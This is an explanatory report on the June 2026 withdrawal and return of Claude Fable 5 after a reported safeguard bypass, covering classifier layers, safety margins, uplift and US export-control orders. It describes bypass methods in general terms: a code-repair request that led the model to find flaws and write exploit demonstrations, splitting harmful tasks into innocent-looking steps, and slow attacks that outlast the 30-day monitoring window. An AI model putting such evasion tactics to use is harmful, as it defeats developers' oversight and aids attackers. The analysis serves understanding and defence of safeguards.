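# Whether a deployed AI model's dangerous abilities can be separated from its safeguards

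## What a safeguarded model is and what it means to bypass it

A safeguarded AI model is a trained model that the public can use only through a service its developer controls. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training and determine what the system can do. The developer puts safeguards around the model, which are any measures that stop harmful use or detect it afterwards. Someone who types a question into a chat window interacts with both the model and its safeguards, and usually cannot tell which of them shaped the answer.

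Developers build such services because some abilities are dual use, meaning they can serve harmless or harmful ends. A model that can find flaws in a company's software helps both engineers trying to patch them and intruders trying to get in. Developers hope safeguards will let them sell most of a model's abilities to everyone and reserve the dangerous ones for people they have checked. Whether this works is disputed. The main case is Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after a reported bypass and restored on 1 July. A bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Much of the published evidence about Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer.

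### One model in two versions

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. A company spokesperson told Semafor that the difference is "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

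One of Anthropic's tests gives an idea of how much the model's abilities differ from what the service provides. The task was to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), with some of the browser's other defences absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards trigger, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic published no such score for Fable 5, but reasoned that a Fable user would get roughly Opus 4.8's performance because the safeguards triggered consistently across its cyber tests. That reasoning covers people who ask openly, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards in the tests behind the Fable 5 cyber results that Anthropic charted in its launch post.

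Mythos 5 has been through the same training as Fable 5, including the training to decline dangerous requests, so it is not quite the bare model either. For some of its weapons tests, the company used a separate "helpful-only" variant without the training to decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successor, Mythos 5.1, describes that model inconsistently, as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another.

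### The path of one request

When a user of the Claude app pastes in a program and asks for an exploit, an access limit already applies, because an ordinary account can use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous tasks, so Fable 5 may then decline the request. This disposition is stored in the model's weights, unlike the other safeguards described here. Anthropic concedes that no single layer is a perfect defence, so it adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as potentially harmful.

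Screening for cybersecurity has two stages. In the first, a probe examines the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text, for all traffic. If the probe flags something, the conversation goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Fable 5 has therefore begun to process the request before anything outside it intervenes, and on a long task the block can come late. In ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing against the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also deliberately sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

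When the safeguards block a request in the app, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Software developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal with a stated reason by default, and have to opt in to this hand-over or build their own. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, a figure that Fortune (2026) also reported from the company. That is an average across all users, whose sessions presumably have mostly nothing to do with hacking or pathogens. A penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its systems) or a virologist would have got the weaker model far more often. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology hand-overs, with the remaining ones going to the newer Opus 5.

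The notice lets honest users know what happened, but attackers can also use it to learn which requests the classifiers catch. Anthropic at first tried to avoid this for requests about building frontier AI models, where it worried about speeding up less careful developers. It planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests, an estimated 0.03% of traffic, without telling the user. The blogger thezvi says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a furious reaction made the company reverse the policy within 48 hours. Anthropic conceded at the time that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean blocking more harmless requests for a while.

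The last safeguard is monitoring. Anthropic requires users, including business customers, to let it keep all their traffic with models of this class for 30 days so that it can look for new bypasses and for attacks spread over many requests. Its safeguards for some earlier models already included more powerful classifiers, run offline to identify bypasses and attempts at them. Monitoring can't take back an answer that a user already has, but it limits how long a working bypass stays useful. This is close to Anthropic's stated aim. The company thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and wants bypasses to require enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

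### Later releases

Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 1 September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again have identical weights. Anthropic now lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it kept a wide safety margin elsewhere.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did something similar that month with GPT-6 Astra. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and restricted its cyber functions. It also staggered the release, starting with vetted participants in its Daybreak programme (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

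Anthropic's newest pair keeps this design. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, presents a single underlying model, with Mythos open to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that the safeguards produce about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and are no less robust. Enterprise customers who have not gone through cyber verification can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes. This gives them some of the restricted ability but limits what they can do with it.

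A release by OpenAI on 5 November may be a bigger change. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that the company trained for security research. The model looks for flaws that an attacker could use, confirms that they are real, and is meant to stay within the limits its users set. OpenAI is expanding access for trusted defenders. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model, which leaves open how much of Astra's training it shares. If OpenAI trained it further for security research, vetted users are getting different weights as well as looser safeguards, and "one model, two sets of safeguards" no longer describes what OpenAI does.

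### Kinds of bypass and what they add

Bypasses vary in breadth. A narrow bypass unblocks one specific behaviour. For example, the model might point out flaws in a piece of code but still refuse to write ransomware. A universal bypass unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so the same technique gets the model to write exploits, write ransomware and plan a break-in.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post that announced the model's return, adds a milder category, the "minor" bypass, which gets the model to do something that the classifiers were blocking only as part of the safety margin. Anthropic put every bypass of Fable 5 reported up to then in this category. That classification is a judgement about harm, and Anthropic was judging its own model.

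Anthropic's documents also differ on what counts as "universal". In the June system card, a universal bypass unblocks most or all cyber tasks, while in *Redeploying Fable 5* it only has to unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. A claim that nobody has found one therefore depends on the definition, and real findings can fall between the two. Within hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a bypass that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but couldn't reliably get a complete one. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal bypass.

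The breadth of a bypass alone doesn't show how much harm it enables, because the attacker may already have had the same help from other sources. The baseline is what a person could do with other available models, tools and information. Uplift is how much more that person can do with the model. For someone looking for holes in a website, the baseline includes every free vulnerability scanner, so the model provides no uplift if it finds only holes that a scanner would find.

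The baseline for measuring uplift changes over time. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic imagines a bypassed model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software. In December 2021, the uplift would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model would count as zero uplift.

The baselines also differ from one measurement to the next. In a trial on novel chemical agents, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The same system card concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift in cybersecurity relative to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. *Redeploying Fable 5* later widened the comparison to existing tools in general, including weaker AI models. A model that gives no uplift over this last baseline could still give a great deal over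 a search engine.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. Anthropic says a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think such attackers were prioritising this. It rated the overall catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

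### Three meanings of "separated"

Two people who disagree about whether a model's dangerous abilities can be separated from its safeguards may be answering different questions.

One of them may be asking whether the service keeps its users from using the ability. Judging by Anthropic's tests, it seems largely to do so for Fable 5 in ordinary use, at least in cybersecurity. A user who asks for an exploit without trying to bypass the safeguards gets either a response from Opus 4.8 or a refusal.

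The other may be asking whether outsiders can defeat the safeguards, either by bypassing them or by stealing the model. Good results in ordinary use are weak evidence here because nobody was attacking the model. To answer the question, people have to try hard to get past the safeguards, and the answer holds only for the attacks they thought of and the time they had.

The question could instead be whether a developer can remove the ability from the model itself. Safeguards like Fable 5's do not attempt this. Mythos 5 shows this, because it has the same weights and writes exploits for vetted users. If the ability were removed, a bypass could not expose it, but defenders would also lose it unless the developer kept a second model for them.

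The first question does not arise in the same form for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer runs no service between the user and the model, so it cannot impose a classifier, a hand-over or a log of requests. A company that hosts such a model can add all of these, but users can avoid them by running a copy elsewhere. Refusal training is the only safeguard included in the download, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove it. The argument then depends on how hard that retraining is and whether the ability was in the weights to begin with. The same would apply to a stolen copy of Mythos 5, so protecting the weights against theft counts as a safeguard even though users never encounter it.

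## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer, because the US government had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals and it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. The order came after Amazon warned officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations on 26 June, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Most of this sequence is clear, but what Amazon found is much less so, and the two parties who have read and described its report give different accounts of it.

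### From launch to shutdown

US officials knew about Fable 5 before it came out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June) says that the company had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company notified the government of the launch several times and that the government did not object. Amazon also had an interest in the launch, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud division, AWS, offered Fable 5 to customers.

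Within two days of the launch, someone publicly claimed that the safeguards had been bypassed, which Anthropic disputed. Little is reliably known about the claim, and Anthropic left it out of its later timeline of the episode. Anthropic came closest to replying in its 12 June statement, where it wrote in general terms that the possible bypasses it had heard of had produced either harmless responses or minor findings, with no uplift specific to Mythos.

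Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon was testing the safeguards. On 18 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the finding.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached Washington. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss something else. Axios' sources describe a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a report. They also say that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning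 likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. These accounts could all be true, but it matters whether Amazon volunteered the warning or answered a question. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Financial Express, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials tried for nearly 24 hours. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and didn't explain further.

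Anthropic probably knew about the bypass by then, since Amazon had told it, but it may not have known that officials considered the bypass a national security matter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, Tom's Hardware reported. In the talks, Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and did not show a flaw in the safeguards, and that other models could do the same things.

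The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### What the order required

The order was a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign national access to it. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's report, which News Times (2026) carried.

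Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" covered everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to such a person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

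Lutnick gave a general reason, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. He did not give the facts behind this warning. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and Harvard Law Review observes that it did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

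Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The bureau does not need other departments to agree. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one.

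The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, which is an odd basis for an order covering foreigners everywhere. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

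Lutnick's letter also raised a legal difficulty by treating access to Fable 5 as a release of the model itself, even though users never obtain its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

A Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will defend this by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The department could then argue that enough access eventually amounts to taking the technology. The essay calls this argument weak, because the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside,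 arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

The order applied the same requirement to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Officials disregarded this difference mainly because they believed Anthropic had not taken the bypass seriously enough.

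The order may have had another reason, but this is not established. Albergotti (2026), citing one unnamed person, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune (2026), retelling the story on 14 June, wrote that the group had used the bypass that Amazon discovered.

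The two versions describe different failures. A group that reached Mythos 5 would have defeated Anthropic's access limits or stolen the model, while a group using Amazon's technique would have got past the safeguards on a product that was already public. Fortune noted that, by Semafor's account, it was unclear how the government had formed its suspicion or what evidence it had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion, and its spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and that the company blocks access from inside China. Neither point rules out a group working from outside China.

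### Two descriptions of Amazon's findings

It is unclear whether anyone has published Amazon's report. Two parties who have read it have described it publicly, and both have a position in the dispute.

One description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of flaws in their software. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote about it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, where she said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She campaigned against the order and signed an open letter from security experts asking the government to lift it. The other description is Anthropic's own, in its 30 June post announcing Fable 5's return.

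Both agree that the technique was an ordinary request to repair code. Beyond that, they report different things.

| | Moussouris | Anthropic, 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Code the researchers used | Open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws | No description |
| Models they tried | Fable 5, Mythos and Opus | Fable 5 |
| What came out | Output that the researchers turned into scripts to test the patches | Several vulnerabilities identified and, in one case, code demonstrating an exploit |
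| Human work afterwards | A manual process of several steps to make the scripts | No description |
| Verdict | Normal defensive work, and no bypass at all | A minor bypass that gave access only to routine defensive work |

The most important difference between the accounts is the exploit code, which Moussouris does not mention. They may still be describing the same thing, because engineers often test a patch by running code that triggers the flaw, so a test script and a demonstration of an exploit can be nearly identical. Even then, the accounts differ on who produced it. Moussouris credits the researchers with several manual steps, while Anthropic writes that the model produced the demonstration. An attacker with little skill would gain more if the model did that work.

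Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June it said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention exploit code, the part of the finding that sounds most like an attack, until 30 June, after it had spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic played down the code's importance, saying that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

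Some public accounts were much more alarming than either description. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, wrote that the bypass had given access to "unrestricted" cybersecurity capabilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. If Moussouris is right about the code, Amazon's work could not have shown that Fable 5 finds flaws nobody knows about, because the researchers already knew about every flaw. The planted flaws were presumably new to the model, so they test whether it can spot a problem it has not read about, but not whether it can find one that experts have missed for years.

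Moussouris and Anthropic also disagree about whether this was a bypass, partly because they use the word differently. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. Anthropic's classifiers are set to block requests to find vulnerabilities, so by that rule the safeguards should have stopped what Fable 5 did. Moussouris judges it by what defenders need and considers it "the model working as intended".

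Amazon itself has said little about the findings. On the eve of Fable 5's return, Amy Herzog, the head of security at AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which praises the revised safeguards but gives no details of the report. On 18 June, four House members had asked Lutnick to provide the technical evaluations behind his order and to say whether other public models had the same ability. They requested an answer by 26 June in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

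### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of government-approved organisations without a licence. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version built for the public, remained under the full restrictions and stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

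OpenAI was also under pressure. On the same day, it said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

The third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to extend access to its other partners, but said it was coordinating with the government on doing so.

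Anthropic and Lutnick emphasized different reasons for the end of the controls. Anthropic said, according to Reuters, that the government lifted them after the company introduced new safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter, relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on the release of current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The department had also re-evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, so the new safeguards may well have influenced the decision, but the public record does not show how much.

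The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or how well the classifier works against variations on the technique.

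Moussouris had predicted in mid-June that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's announcement supports the second part of that prediction, at least to some degree. Whether the classifier is a meaningful fix depends on its purpose. It stops Fable 5 from doing something it was not meant to do, but on Anthropic's own evidence it does little to hinder an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, the user may get much the same help from the weaker model.

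Amazon's Herzog wrote that the company's testers had worked with Anthropic on the changes, and that Fable 5 now offered strong reasoning without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities. This assessment carries some weight because Amazon had raised the alarm, but Amazon was also about to resume selling access to the model.

Anthropic claims a more independent endorsement from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It is unclear whether CAISI has published this view itself. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes it to Anthropic.

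CAISI's own view would be useful because the government has also cited the centre. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job. Anthropic therefore cites CAISI when praising Fable 5's safeguards at launch, while Kessler cited it when defending the decision to restrict the model three days after launch. These positions are compatible, since a tester may find safeguards very strong and an official may still think the remaining risk is too high. But Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded about Fable 5 before 12 June, or whether it had examined Amazon's report by then.

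## The case for judging the model together with its safeguards

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 starts from the claim that it does not carry the same risk as Mythos 5, although Lutnick's order put both under the same restriction. Anthropic argues that if outsiders can reach Fable 5 only through a service with safeguards, the risk of releasing it is the risk of that service, however dangerous the weights would be without the safeguards.

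Anthropic reasoned this way when it announced the model's return. It wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so both statements can be true only if a product's abilities are what its users can get it to do.

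A developer that judged a release by its underlying model alone would have to withhold Fable 5 from everyone, even though, by Anthropic's count, the safeguards never trigger in the great majority of sessions, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. Safeguards also let a developer treat fields differently. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 that dropped the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones, which would be pointless if the weights alone determined the risk.

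On the night of the order, Anthropic also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow bypass, and that recalling models over such bypasses would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that OpenAI was already making a similar bet on safeguards and vetting.

Anthropic's own risk assessments also consider the underlying model, not only the service. For the June system card, Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, because it considered the underlying model's ability most relevant to the risk. In August, it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor in biology "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", which only makes sense if "Fable 5" means the underlying model. The two approaches are compatible if tests without safeguards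 measure the dangerous abilities the model has, and tests of the safeguards measure how much of those abilities users can still reach. But then "no unique offensive capabilities" is a conclusion about the safeguards, and its reliability depends on theirs.

### What the classifiers are meant to block

In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

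| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
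| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, while accepting some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic drew these lines according to whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Defenders regularly do some of the things on the prohibited list, such as evading detection software, but Anthropic thinks attackers gain far more from them. In the high-risk category, a penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and a classifier can't verify from the text who the sender is or whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic therefore blocks both on Fable 5 and relies on vetting to serve the tester elsewhere.

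Anthropic wants to allow most searching for vulnerabilities, because it believes that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. It makes an exception for flaws that other widely available models would miss. This rule is hard for a classifier to apply, because when someone asks Fable 5 to check a file for security problems, nobody knows until the model has looked whether it will find a trivial mistake or a flaw that experts have overlooked for years.

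Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. This complicates its account of Amazon's finding, which included exploit code. By Anthropic's list, that code seems high-risk, yet Anthropic called the whole finding a minor bypass and pointed out that other models could produce the same code. Anthropic can reasonably classify a request by the activity or by what the answer adds to existing tools, but the two methods classify this case differently.

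For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted an easier rule to apply. Any user may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. The distinction is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can get that code too.

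One of Anthropic's tests suggests that allowing the search for vulnerabilities adds fairly little risk. In OSS-Fuzz, a test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 at least crashed the target in 78.7% of trials, and the weaker Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was much better at the next step, gaining control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. These results suggest that the more dangerous difference between the models is in exploitation, which Fable 5.1's classifiers still block.

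### The safety margin

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. In simplified terms, a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Developers create a safety margin by lowering the cut-off, which catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

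Making a classifier stricter can block many more harmless sessions. Suppose, using invented numbers, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful. One setting of the classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, so it misses 5 harmful sessions and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting catches 99% of the harmful sessions and blocks 5% of the harmless ones, so it misses only 1 harmful session but blocks about 50,000 harmless ones.

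The stricter setting thus stops 4 more harmful sessions but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra harmful session stopped. Most blocked sessions are harmless under either setting because harmful sessions are so rare. Roughly 1 blocked session in 100 is harmful under the looser setting and 1 in 500 under the stricter one. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful instead of 100, the stricter setting would block only about 100 extra harmless sessions for each extra harmful one it stopped.

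Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much damage a missed session could do and how much a blocked user loses. Anthropic's hand-over to an Opus model reduces the user's loss, since most blocked users of its apps get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. That makes a wide margin easier to justify. Making the classifier more accurate is more valuable than making it stricter. Greater accuracy can reduce both missed sessions and mistaken blocks, while a stricter cut-off reduces missed sessions only by increasing mistaken blocks.

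The margin also explains why Anthropic is not very worried about some bypasses. Someone who gets a request through the margin gets an answer that Anthropic already considered unlikely to do harm and would have allowed if its classifier were more precise. Harmful requests are further from the boundary, so the same trick may not work on them. Such a bypass exposes little, provided that Anthropic has put the right requests in the margin.

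A margin bypass may still be a useful start for an attacker. An attacker can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, and Anthropic built an automated attacker that does this because real attackers could. Attackers can also build on a partial success, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did when they extended their bypass from single questions to several steps of an attack. Their first bypass already reached offensive material, though, so it isn't an example of a margin bypass leading to something worse.

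### Narrow, expensive and short-lived bypasses

The worked example counts each harmful session once, but a blocked attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, the figure would be 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that detects a task once will probably detect it again, and attackers learn from each block. Even so, blocking most attempts isn't enough if nobody notices the repeated ones.

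Anthropic therefore uses several layers of safeguards, which it calls "defense in depth". It says the first aim is to make any bypass either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce. A narrow bypass limits an attacker because a serious intrusion takes many different steps, and a technique that works for one may fail at the next. A universal bypass would work across all of them, so Anthropic tries to ensure that finding one takes a lot of resources. When it trained the cyber classifiers, Anthropic gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

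The layers are also meant to fail separately. This is sensible, because an attacker who persuades the model to cooperate still has to get past a second system. When an AI researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only gotten the model past its own refusals, which does not disable the classifiers. SecurityWeek's report gives Anthropic's account, not an independent test of the classifiers. The separation is also incomplete, because the first stage of the cyber screening uses the model's internal activations.

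The second aim is to detect successful bypasses. A classifier checks one conversation at a time, so an attack spread over many conversations may show up only in the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic retains. Anthropic says that it logs every time a person looks at this data, deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases, and won't use it for training or for anything unrelated to safety.

Once Anthropic learns of a bypass, it has to repair the weakness, usually by retraining a classifier on the new technique. To learn of bypasses sooner, it opened a reporting programme for security researchers on HackerOne and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, it promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

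### How long the safeguards have to hold

Anthropic wrote in its June statement that people will probably find universal bypasses eventually, so it does not claim that the dangerous abilities are permanently out of reach. According to the system card, Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" (people who attack a system to test it). Its case therefore depends on how few people can produce a bypass, how soon Anthropic notices and how quickly it can respond.

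Safeguards that take several days of expert work to bypass would stop a curious amateur and most petty criminals. It is less clear that they would stop a ransomware group or an intelligence service, for which a few days of skilled labour is a small expense. Anthropic expects determined adversaries because cyberattacks can be lucrative. The work also falls mainly on whoever finds the bypass first. Once that person publishes or sells it, others can use it with much less effort, and protection then depends on detecting and fixing the bypass.

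Detection is harder to assess from outside. The Amazon episode is weak evidence about it because, according to Fortune, Anthropic learned of that bypass from Amazon and not from its own monitoring. A careful attacker would also avoid the heavy, repeated use that makes a bypass easy to spot. If the attacker works slowly over several months, Anthropic will normally have deleted the early conversations by the time the later ones look suspicious.

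Repair can be slow too. Anthropic concedes that ordinary software flaws are easier to find and fix than bypasses of a language model. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code, but developers have to train a classifier to recognise a technique and its variations without blocking too much else. The classifier that Anthropic added after the withdrawal flags more harmless coding requests, so the repair inconveniences users who had nothing to do with the bypass.

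Delaying and detecting misuse works better against some dangers than others. An attacker who needs the model's help throughout a long break-in loses it when Anthropic fixes the bypass or closes the account. But a fix the next day is too late if a single answer has already provided a working exploit or solved the one design problem holding up a weapons project. Delay and detection are therefore a stronger argument for letting the public use a model that could help run long cyberattacks than one that could supply a missing piece of biological knowledge. Anthropic's much broader block on biology at launch is consistent with this, since it judged that misuse there could be catastrophic.

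Judging the service is also difficult because Anthropic can change it at any time. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that anyone who measures the model's performance with its classifiers on is measuring a system that keeps changing, and the same applies to safety. Between June and September, Anthropic added a cyber classifier, rewrote the biology classifier and, with Fable 5.1, began to allow searches of source code. A test from June is good evidence about the service in June, but testers have to repeat it after each substantial change.

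### What harmless users lose

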